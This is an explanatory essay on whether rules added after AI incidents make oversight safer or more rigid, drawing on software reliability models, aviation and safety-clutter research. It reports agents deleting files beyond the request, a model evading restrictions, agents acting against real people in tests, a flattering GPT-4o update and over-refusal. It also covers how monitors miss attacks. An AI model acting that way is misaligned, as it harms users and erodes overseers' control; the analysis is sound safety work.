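# Does fixing AI oversight after each incident make it safer or more rigid?

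## How an AI incident becomes a new rule, and what would count as success

Companies that build AI systems test a model before release, restrict what it can access, watch what it does, require approval for risky steps and keep staff ready to step in. Together these checks form an oversight pipeline. When an AI system causes harm despite these checks, or breaks a limit its developer set, the developer investigates the incident and usually changes something to prevent a repeat. That change, called a fix, may be a new rule, monitor or test, a round of training, or a redesign.

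Safety researchers disagree about what happens as fixes accumulate. One possibility is convergence, in which serious failures become rarer for a given amount of use until they reach a low level. Another, which can happen at the same time, is ossification, in which rules pile up, hardly anyone removes them, and people and machines have less and less room to respond to a new situation.

The word "incident" has a narrow and a broad sense. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the narrow one, following the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines an "AI incident" as an event that leads to harm and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly do so. Developers tend to use the broad sense and also log failed attempts, because a command that failed by luck exposes the same flaw in the checks as one that worked.

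### The parts of an oversight pipeline

The checks matter most for agents, which are AI models that work through a task on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a coding agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting temporary files. The agent deletes them, finds the drive still nearly full, and also deletes a folder named "old_runs". The folder holds a colleague's results, and nobody had asked the agent to touch it.

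Real cases are similar. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side versions of a program's code. The agent issued a delete command on the remote copy, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes an agent that erased users' files and entire operational databases without consent.

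The first step is testing before release, when evaluators give the model staged tasks and look for bad habits. The invented agent passed because no staged task included a crowded drive with somebody else's folder on it. More tests would help, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

A developer can also limit the agent's access by running it in a sandbox, an environment with no route to the outside, or by sorting actions by how much damage they could do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts them into three tiers in its "auto mode". The first tier, reading and searching files, needs no check. The second, editing files inside the project folder, also needs none, since the user can review those edits through version control. The third tier is everything else, including shell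 commands and changes outside the project, and goes to an automated check. In the invented case, the agent inherited the engineer's permissions, which covered the whole drive.

Monitors watch the agent at work. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four things that overseers can examine: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), its actions, and its messages to other agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as a frontier model that reviews another model's actions and written reasoning. Some developers use several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on activations, then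 escalates to a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response.

Designers disagree about how much a monitor should read. The monitor in Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. For the deleted folder, the hard part would be deciding whether the user's phrase "temporary files" covers "old_runs". In most misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

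With an approval request, a person decides the same question before the command runs. The invented engineer had already clicked "approve" forty times that afternoon and clicked it again. After that, human responders handle the case. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor's alarm can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. No alarm went off in the invented case. The colleague noticed the loss the next morning, and an administrator restored most of the folder from a backup.

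The last part of the pipeline is the power to pause, which can apply to one session, a whole deployment or the training of a model. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test went beyond their task and acted against real people. It resumed most of its evaluation work only after it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks while it made its research environments more secure.

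### Six possible fixes for one deletion

The developer's fix depends on what it thinks caused the incident. Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors (training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information at hand) and cognitive errors (the agent misreads a situation or decides badly). A single incident usually has causes of all three kinds, and each suggests a different fix. In the invented example, training may have rewarded the agent for finishing the job whatever the consequences, the request was vague and the permissions too broad, and the agent mistook a live folder for an abandoned one.

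The quickest fix is a written instruction never to delete anything outside the folder that the user names, which takes a minute to write. The model then has to work with that instruction on every task, along with all those added after earlier incidents, even though the great majority of tasks involve no deletion. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs.

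A new monitor, or a new rule for an existing one, also acts on every later task. Claude Code's check has more than twenty block rules by default, including one against mass deletion of cloud storage. Its first stage, a fast filter set to err towards blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which reasons before it decides, reviews the flagged actions and cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. But it also lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is too small to give the exact figures much weight, but the trade-off between false alarms and misses is general.

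An approval step uses up human attention and may add less safety than its designers expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were probably less careful than people protecting their own files would be. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue, and it means that each added prompt makes the others less effective.

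To turn an incident into an evaluation, the developer rebuilds the crowded drive as a test and runs it on every later model before release. This takes the developer's testing time but places no burden on the user. The test can show that a model is unfit for release or needs more work, but it can't stop a deletion in progress. OpenAI reports that when its model improved on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use.

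Retraining changes the model itself and adds no steps to people's work, but its drawbacks are harder to see. Ezell and colleagues note that feedback rewarding harmlessness can produce a model that refuses too much. They also cite an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said the problem may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial.

The developer can also limit the agent's access to one folder instead of the whole drive. Later tasks then don't have to pass a check, and no monitor has to judge what the user meant. The restriction burdens only the tasks that need wider access and whoever has to configure the exceptions. For that reason, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

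Developers rarely respond to an incident with just one kind of fix. After its long-running model evaded restrictions during internal use, OpenAI built new evaluations, retrained the model, added a monitor that follows whole sessions and gave users a better view of the agent's work. It later adjusted the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions. Counting new rules would miss this kind of maintenance.

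### What to count

Convergence means that the number of serious failures in a period (F), divided by the amount of use (U), falls towards a low level as fixes accumulate. Dividing by use matters because AI use is growing quickly. If a developer has ten serious deletions in one million sessions one year and twelve in four million the next, the number of deletions has risen, but the rate has fallen from ten per million to three.

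Both the numerator and the denominator need care. Counting "serious" incidents requires a threshold. Anthropic rates harm from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, and puts the deletion of rows from a live database at 7. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm at level 7 or above, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. The rate across all sessions must be far lower, and the comparison holds only if the flagging worked equally well in both groups. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases and grades each by the level of oversight that would have caught or stopped it. This count is even less informative because it has no denominator, and METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies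 missed or did not report.

Ossification needs several measures. The simplest is the rule stock, which is the number of instructions, block rules, monitors, approval steps and tests in force. Its long-run size depends on the removal rate, the share of the stock that the developer retires in a period. A developer that adds ten rules a quarter and retires 5% of the stock each quarter will level off at 200 rules. If it retires none, it will have 400 after ten years, and the number will keep rising. The count is crude because one approval step that interrupts everybody hinders work more than fifty tests that run overnight before a release, so it makes sense to keep a separate count of the rules that affect daily work.

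The false alarm rate measures the friction that those rules cause. A single monitor with a rate of 0.4% causes nearly negligible friction, wrongly blocking about two of every 500 harmless actions an agent takes. But if twenty separate monitors each had that rate and erred independently, together they would block nearly 8% of harmless actions.

Performance on failures that nobody foresaw is the hardest thing to measure. It is also where brittleness would show, because a brittle system copes with everything on its list and fails suddenly outside it. One approach is to hide part of the test from the developer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past Anthropic's check, let the company strengthen the check, and then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger check caught about half of the attacks that the original check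 missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original caught. So the repair worked on more than the examples that prompted it. However, the hidden attacks came from the same firm and the same two-week pilot, and a real surprise would differ more from those examples. A developer can measure performance on real surprises only by recording, after each new incident, whether the existing checks caught it.

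Failure rate and rule stock can move independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Rule stock steady or shrinking | Rule stock growing, few removals |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious failures per unit of use falling** | Convergence without ossification. The developer narrows the agent's access and retires the prompts this makes redundant. | Convergence and ossification together. Deletions become rare while prompts, instructions and block rules multiply. |
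| **Serious failures per unit of use flat or rising** | Neither. The developer changes little, or swaps one ineffective rule for another. | Ossification without convergence. Every deletion produces a rule, and deletions continue. |

The top right cell is the hard one to interpret. The rules may have reduced failures, or a better model may have done so while the rules accumulated without helping. A falling failure rate can also hide growing brittleness until something unfamiliar happens.

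### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), describes two approaches to safety. Safety-I defines safety as the condition in which as few things as possible go wrong. Its method, "find and fix", is to trace a failure to its cause, then eliminate the cause or put a barrier in front of it. This assumes that a system can be taken apart and that each part either works or fails. Safety-II defines safety as the condition in which as many things as possible go right. Its method is to study ordinary work, on the view that success and failure both come from the everyday adjustments people make to changing conditions. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, Safety-I investigators examine the failure, while Safety-II investigators pay at least as much attention to the 9,999 successes.

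After the folder was deleted, investigators using Safety-I would ask why the agent deleted it and which barrier would have stopped it. Investigators using Safety-II would ask what usually makes clean-ups on that drive go well. Perhaps engineers message each other before they delete anything old, an undocumented habit that no agent has learned. A false alarm is not a failure under Safety-I, because no harm occurred, but it is one under Safety-II, because a legitimate task did not go as intended.

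The white paper also distinguishes work as imagined (what designers and managers believe happens or should happen) from work as done (what actually happens). It mentions publicly funded health systems with over 2,000 policies technically in operation, and argues that staff who tried to apply all of them continuously would bring the system to a halt. Similarly, the designers of approval prompts imagine a developer who reads and weighs each command, but developers at work have deadlines and approve nearly everything.

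Hollnagel and colleagues present the two views as complementary. They write that most adverse events are simple enough for find and fix, or can be treated as simple without serious consequences, but that a growing number can't be handled this way. Their case for Safety-II rests on the skill of clinicians, whose improvisation they see as the reason care usually succeeds. That argument extends more easily to the engineers and responders around an AI system than to the agent itself, which was improvising when it deleted the folder.

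## The case that each fix makes the system safer

Supporters of find and fix claim that a failure reveals a flaw nobody had thought to look for, and that a properly repaired flaw stays repaired. If both claims are true, each incident leaves the system with one fewer flaw, and serious failures should become rarer for as long as people keep using the system and engineers keep repairing it.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to AI in July 2026 when it argued for iterative deployment, which means giving a model to a few users first and widening access in stages. No fixed set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, so some failures will appear only in use. The developer should therefore let them appear while few people have access, monitors are running, and someone can still pause the model or roll it back. It should then use what it learns to improve its tests and safeguards before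 widening access.

The deleted folder shows why this argument is persuasive. After the deletion, any engineer could write the missing test in an afternoon. If the flaw appears among a hundred users, the developer learns roughly what it would have learned from a million, and far fewer people are harmed.

The argument depends on early failures being survivable. OpenAI warns that the failures evaluations miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks, so the lessons have to come early, while failures do little harm. A small trial is also likely to reveal only common flaws. A failure that happens once in a million sessions has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of ten thousand.

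### Counting down the faults

Engineers describe this kind of progress with reliability growth models, which the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) defines as estimating or predicting how a system's reliability improves with more testing. Jelinski and Moranda proposed the simplest of these models for software in 1972.

Suppose a program contains N faults, and each causes an average of r failures per day. The program then fails an average of rN times per day. Whenever it fails, engineers find and remove the fault responsible. After k fixes, N − k faults remain, so the failure rate is r(N − k) per day.

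With 50 faults and r = 0.01 a day, the program initially fails 0.5 times a day, or once every two days. After 40 fixes, ten faults remain and the rate is 0.1 a day, or once every ten days. The average wait for the next failure is 1 divided by the current rate, so adding up the waits gives the average time the work takes.

| Fixes made | Failures per day | Average days to reach this point |
|---|---|---|
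| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 90 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 157 |
| 50 | 0 | 450 |

The last ten faults take nearly twice as long to appear as the first forty because the earlier fixes worked. Engineers learn from failures, and there are fewer failures to learn from.

In practice nobody knows N or r beforehand, and *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* (Spreij, 1985) covers the statistical problem of estimating them from a record of failures. Real faults also differ in how often they cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield dealt with this by working out the worst case in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996), and they set out the proof again in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002).

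A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of staying hidden for a time T, where e is about 2.718. If it stays hidden, it adds λ to the future failure rate, so its expected contribution is λe^(−λT). By time T, engineers have almost certainly found and removed a fault that causes frequent failures. A fault that rarely causes a failure may well remain, but it adds little to the failure rate. The expected contribution is largest for a fault between these extremes, at λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). N faults together therefore contribute at most N/(eT).

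For the program with 50 faults, the bound after 157 days is about 0.12 failures a day, not far above the 0.10 that the equal-rate model gives for that date. After a year, the bound is 0.05. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as much use, which is slow, but the bound never stops falling. It applies to the average over many such programs, so a single program can do worse. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield also derived a less pessimistic figure from evidence that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few faults cause failures far more often than the rest.

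For an AI system, it makes sense to measure T in sessions instead of days. With fifty faults and four million sessions, the expected rate is at most 4.6 failures per million sessions, however the faults are spread. A heavily used system accumulates sessions quickly, so growth in use speeds up learning even as it increases the number of incidents.

### Faults too rare to fix, and fixes that add faults

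This doesn't mean a developer should fix everything. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied whether customers should install fixes for known software defects in advance or wait until a defect caused them trouble. He modeled problems as random events, with each defect causing them at its own rate. Most of the benefit of fixing in advance came from a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which users ran into early in the software's life. After the code had been used for some hundreds of months, the typical customer did better to deal with most newly found defects only when they caused a problem.

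Part of the reason is that someone has to prepare, distribute and install each fix, and part is that a fix may contain an error of its own. An AI developer faces the same choice when it considers a rule to block something that might happen once in a decade, and that rule would also apply to every task in the meantime.

To add errors in fixes to the model, suppose each fix creates a new fault with probability p. Repairing the original N faults creates about Np new ones, repairing those creates Np², and so on. The total number of fixes is N + Np + Np² + ... = N/(1 − p). With 50 original faults, a p of 0.1 means about 56 fixes, a p of 0.5 means 100, and a p of 0.9 means 500. The engineers eventually finish if p is below 1, but not otherwise.

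This calculation doesn't count the burden each fix adds. Even in the optimists' model, the failures can stop while the system becomes more rigid. If every fix is a rule and nobody removes any, then at p = 0.9 the failures stop, but the developer is left with 500 rules for 50 original faults.

### What has to be true for the countdown to work

The basic model depends on a fixed stock of faults, on people noticing failures, and on fixes that remove causes.

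The assumption that the stock of faults is fixed becomes less realistic whenever AI developers release a new model, because the new model brings faults of its own. Bishop and Bloomfield also assume that the mix of tasks stays the same. If users start giving an agent a new kind of job, a fault that had never mattered can start causing failures every day.

The bound can be adjusted for failures that people overlook. If each fault causes d failures before somebody corrects it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT), which grows in proportion to d. With 50 faults that each cause ten failures before anyone acts, the bound after a year is 0.5 a day. This equals the example's starting rate, so the bound does not yet guarantee any improvement. Making failures easier to see would lower the bound with little effort, and this is perhaps the best argument for logging near misses and failed attempts alongside actual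 harm.

It is harder to establish whether fixes remove causes. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) examined 13 reports that software companies had published after serious failures. The reports listed 50 lessons, and 29 of these came with at least one planned action. The findings are preliminary, and the companies may have recorded actions for the other 21 elsewhere. But Sillito and Pope also describe a team at a large technology company that drew the lesson "configuration is code" from a failure affecting millions of users, meaning that engineers should treat a change to settings as carefully as a change to the program. The engineers fixed the specific problems, but changes to settings kept causing incidents. When the team discussed the lesson over lunch, they could not agree on what it required of them.

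In the model's terms, the engineers in that story removed one fault but not its source. An AI developer would do the same if it banned deleting folders named "old_runs" but did nothing about agents that guess what they may delete.

### The record of commercial aviation

Aviation is the standard example of an industry that learned from its failures, and like the railways, it has records long enough to show a trend. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing's data, reports that the fatal accident rate for commercial jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to below five by 1969. More recently, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, and the rate of all accidents was 35% lower, while departures grew by 22%.

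IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts propeller-driven turboprops as well as jets. It reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. For accidents in general, the improvement may be somewhat larger than IATA's figures show, because it has not adjusted its $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005 and so now counts milder accidents.

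The latest year looks worse. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, compared with a five-year average of six. The accidents killed 394 people on board, about twice the average, including 241 on Air India flight 171. Boeing leaves that crash out of its statistics because the cause is still unclassified. Including it would raise the number of fatal accidents in the latest decade of Boeing's data from 31 to 32, so the long-term trend would hardly change.

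Hollnagel, whose Safety-II is the main alternative to find and fix (Safety-I), doesn't dispute Safety-I's record. *Right Flight* (Darby, 2014), a review of his book on the two approaches, credits Safety-I with "huge success in risk reduction" and notes that Hollnagel does not suggest it is holding progress back.

Even so, a falling accident rate doesn't prove that anyone learned from the accidents, because the industry could have improved for other reasons. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing airlines. They collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997, and checked whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents in the period that followed. They allowed for differences in size, age, profits and the severity of past events.

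Airlines that had more accidents and incidents later had lower rates of them. This is consistent with the airlines having learned, but some of it could be chance, since an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a more ordinary year.

Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines improved more when the causes of their past accidents and incidents were more varied. They sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four.

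They think that variety in what goes wrong makes people look harder for the causes. When the same thing keeps going wrong, it is easy to blame the pilot and stop there. An executive told them about an airline that had two apparently unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the aircraft de-iced. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The airline did not see that its own pressure for on-time departures had contributed to both accidents until it considered them together. The statistics fit this explanation, since airlines with varied histories also had fewer pilot errors later, but they can't show whether managers had looked deeper or pilots had learned more.

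Another of their results only partly fits the countdown model. If an airline removed the cause each time something went wrong, many past events with a given cause should be followed by fewer events with that cause. Haunschild and Sullivan found this only for events that had a single cause. Where several causes had combined, past experience of a cause did not reduce its recurrence. Airlines did learn from failure, but their learning from complicated accidents didn't work by removing one cause at a time.

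The causes of accidents also became more varied over the period. Airlines may have dealt with the simple causes and left the complicated ones, much as the model predicts for rare faults. Haunschild and Sullivan offer other explanations, including more complex aircraft, more thorough investigators, and the rules themselves, which multiply after accidents and can move errors to less visible parts of the system. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

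Aviation also falls short on noticing and recording failures. IATA found that states completed only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as international rules require. Africa had the lowest share, at 19%, and the highest accident rate. But completing reports is evidently not enough by itself to keep accident rates low, since the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had the highest share, at 81%, and an accident rate well above the world average.

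### Did better aircraft do the work?

One objection is that flying became safer because aircraft improved, not because of the rules. Haunschild and Sullivan's results give this some support. The largest carriers did not benefit from variety in their own accidents. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, but the measure of industry experience combines lessons from other airlines, changes in regulation and general improvements in technology.

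The figures that best support the objection are in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which divides jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average fatal accident rate for each. The averages for the two oldest generations date from earlier decades, when those aircraft still flew in large numbers.

| Jet generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
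|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe flight limits | 0.04 |

Comparing the first generation with the fourth is unfair because the older aircraft flew when training, airports and air traffic control were also worse. The third and fourth generations make a better comparison, since both were flying in the decade to 2025, and the fatal accident rate of the newer one was less than a third of the older one's. Airlines that fly older jets may differ in other ways, and Airbus has a commercial interest in the answer, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Still, a gap that size is hard to explain by rules that apply to both generations.

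But technology cannot be the whole explanation. For jets alone, IATA reports 5.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025 for airlines registered in Africa and 0.14 for those in North Asia, a nearly fortyfold difference among airlines that buy from much the same manufacturers. Older fleets probably account for part of it, but accident rates differ far less between the two latest generations of aircraft. Much of the rest presumably comes from maintenance, training, airports and supervision. IATA also reports 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on its safety audit register and 2.55 for those that are not, although careful airlines may be more likely to join.

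Much of the technology was a fix for earlier accidents, so the objection is also wrong to treat technology and learning from accidents as competing explanations. Crews kept flying working aircraft into the ground, so manufacturers added better navigation displays and a system that warns of terrain ahead. Airbus puts the resulting fall in such accidents at 87% between the second and third generations of aircraft. The electronic limits on the fourth generation coincided with a further 91% fall in accidents where the crew lost control in flight. Engineers knew which kinds of crash to design against because investigators had spent decades working out how aircraft crashed.

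The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that failures are informative. It is a stronger argument against the idea that any kind of fix is good enough, because a terrain warning works on every approach to every mountain, while a new paragraph in the manual may cover only the approach where the last crash happened. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology, and doesn't try to say how much each contributed. Separating their effects would be hard, since the same investigations led to both the equipment and the rules.

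## The case that rules added after incidents make oversight brittle

Airlines follow thick rule books and rarely have fatal accidents, so anyone who argues that rules make a system brittle has to explain aviation's safety record. Resilience engineers, who study how organisations cope with events they did not plan for, accept that procedures helped, but argue that the record also depends on pilots, mechanics and controllers constantly adjusting those procedures to circumstances the writers never considered. If they are right, a developer that adds a rule after every incident will handle repeats of old incidents well, but its staff and its models will have less freedom to respond when something new goes wrong.

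### Rules describe the last incident

People write a rule after an incident with that incident in mind, but the next one will differ. Even a good procedure leaves some decisions to the people following it. Dekker's *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003) gives the example of the checklist airline pilots run before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels and setting the flaps, and a computer could perform them in a fixed order. Yet nobody had fully automated the list when Dekker wrote, because timing and workload vary between approaches, and the crew has to judge when to do each item.

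People fill these gaps, mostly without anyone noticing. When aircraft mechanics sign off a repair, their supervisors assume they followed the procedure. But the mechanics may have lacked the right tool or had half an hour before the next flight, and they sign to say they got the job done anyway.

In *Safety II professionals* (2020), Provan, Woods and colleagues call the usual way of managing safety "centralised control". Managers decide what is safe, write it down and check that everyone complies, assuming that the plan is more or less complete. The paper favours "guided adaptability", its name for Safety-II in practice, in which safety staff study how people deal with surprises and give them the means to do it well. A large part of the staff's job is then deciding when to enforce the plan and when to support a departure from it.

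Under centralised control, an accident usually produces more rules. After US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters sent out documents several inches thick to "absolutely guarantee" that it would not happen again. Accident investigators compare what people did with what the procedure required and treat the differences as causes. One study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviations from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that pilots may deviate just as often on uneventful flights. If they deviate on 60% of the flights that crash and 60% of those that land safely, the deviations don't explain the crashes, and investigators who look only at crashes can't discover this.

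In 2001 René Amalberti, a French specialist in human error, warned that organisations whose systems are already very safe, with around one disaster in ten million events, eventually make safety worse if they just keep tightening the same measures. Part of the difficulty is that the effect of a new rule becomes too small to detect. Suppose airlines make 40 million flights a year at that rate, and a new rule prevents a tenth of the disasters. Over ten years the expected number falls from 40 to 36, but chance alone commonly moves such a count by six in either direction. Nobody could tell from the accident record whether the rule had worked or whether it was safe to drop. AI oversight is nowhere near this level of safety, so developers can still measure what most of their rules do.

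### The double bind

In 1998, the crew of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, smelled burning and then saw smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the crew lost control, and all 229 people on board died.

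Dekker uses the crash to illustrate a double bind. Operators may cause a disaster either by keeping to a procedure that no longer fits or by departing from it without knowing enough, and investigators will blame them for inflexibility in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. The example is weaker than it looks, because Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2003 that the fire spread too fast for a safe landing at Halifax even if the crew had begun their approach as soon as they radioed for help, though the crew had no way of knowing that. Dekker's other case, the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, is clearer, because the firefighters who died were those who obeyed the standing order to carry their tools everywhere.

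Managers often respond by enforcing procedures more strictly, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a procedure fits 950 out of 1,000 situations.

| | Lenient enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows a procedure that does not fit | 5 | 30 |
| Operator departs from a procedure that fits | 95 | 10 |
| All errors | 100 | 40 |

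Strict enforcement cuts the total by more than half, which looks like progress in everyday statistics, but it makes failures to adapt six times as common. In this example, it does more harm overall if a failure to adapt is more than 3.4 times as harmful as a needless departure. In Dekker's account of how people fail to adapt, those under pressure to comply want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and gathering it takes time that an emergency may not allow.

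Only better judgement reduces both errors at once. Dekker therefore wants organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people to adapt. For instance, an airline could teach pilots which tasks to drop first when they have too many. But Dekker admits that researchers knew little about how to teach this skill in general, and that giving people leeway without the skill leads to more failed improvisations.

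An AI agent can end up in the same bind. Its developer might have told it never to delete anything outside the folder the user names, while a script it started is filling a neighbouring folder with junk and will fill the shared drive in minutes. If the agent obeys, everyone's work stops, but if it deletes the junk, it may also delete a colleague's results. It could instead stop the script and ask a person, which helps only if somebody competent answers quickly. Dekker's argument assumes operators whose judgement can improve with practice. A developer that doubts its model's judgement has a good reason to enforce the rules strictly on the model and let its human responders adapt them.

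### How safety clutter builds up

Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work itself safer. They identified three mechanisms that produce it, which *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises as duplication, generalisation and over-specification.

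Duplication means two activities do the same job. In Workplace Health and Safety Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), a recorded talk, Provan describes a company that made drivers fill in a form with their route and planned breaks. It later installed equipment that tracked every vehicle around the clock, but kept the form. A developer might similarly add an approval prompt for an AI agent's deletions, then confine the agent to one folder that holds nothing of value, and leave the prompt in place.

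Rae goes further in the podcast *What is safety clutter?*, arguing that when two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. This is too strong for checks that make mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous commands, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. The second monitor is clutter if it misses the same commands as the first, as it might if both run on the same model. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) draws on Scott Sagan's work on guarding nuclear sites and puts such shared weaknesses first among the reasons why extra safeguards can help less than expected or even backfire.

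Generalisation means that a rule spreads beyond the situation that justified it. Provan describes companies that required permits for high-risk jobs, thought they worked, and extended them to every job. Workers had to complete five or ten times as many permits, became quick at it, and stopped treating the dangerous jobs, about 20% of the total, any differently. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it responded to the deleted folder by requiring approval for every file change, including changes to the agent's own scratch files. The people approving those changes might then refuse fewer dangerous ones, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up.

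Over-specification means that a simple precaution becomes too detailed to use. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from across the Australian construction industry for *Decluttering Safety*. A union representative complained of 32-page documents on how to do a job safely, and had trouble remembering them after the first few pages. An employers' representative had seen such documents reach 60 to 90 pages. Nobody read them, so firms added a short card covering the same hazards, and over-specification led to duplication. In AI, for example, the instruction "delete only files that you created" could grow, one incident at a time, into three pages of folder names and exceptions. Every line would address a real case, but a model might overlook the principle and assume it may delete files in any folder missing from the list.

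The 2018 paper attributes the build-up to safety work being easier to add than to remove, and to the occasions for adding it coming more often. Incidents and audits prompt additions, while few organisations set aside time to ask what they could stop doing. A researcher quoted in *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from the safety software company myosh, says that none of the organisations they studied demanded evidence before adding an activity. According to Provan, people who question a form look as if they don't care about safety, and their colleagues worry about going to jail if they drop the form and an accident follows. The incentives in an AI company are presumably similar. An engineer who removes a block rule may have to answer for the next deletion, but will probably never hear about the tasks slowed down by a rule they added.

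Provan describes a mine where workers filled in a card before each task to identify hazards. Managers said the cards were working, citing the fact that people filled them in. Provan and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. By the third day nobody had fixed the machine, but the job was due, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes. The cards may still have made some people stop and think, even if they didn't record a hazard.

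### What researchers saw on construction sites

Raheemy and colleagues studied clutter in North American construction, where serious injuries and deaths have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. They held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 experienced safety specialists. One researcher also spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following supervisors, crew leaders and others through whole shifts and asking what each safety task was for and what it took to complete. The team analysed the focus group and site data separately, then compared them.

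They concluded that whether an activity is clutter depends on how people carry it out, so the same briefing can be useful in one firm and wasteful in another. They sorted the wasteful features into 11 types in four families.

| Family | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | A permit needs signatures from four departments, though only one has relevant oversight |
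| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A welder has to take training on hazards that have nothing to do with welding |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | Lessons from past incidents sit in quarterly files, and a search returns hundreds of results |
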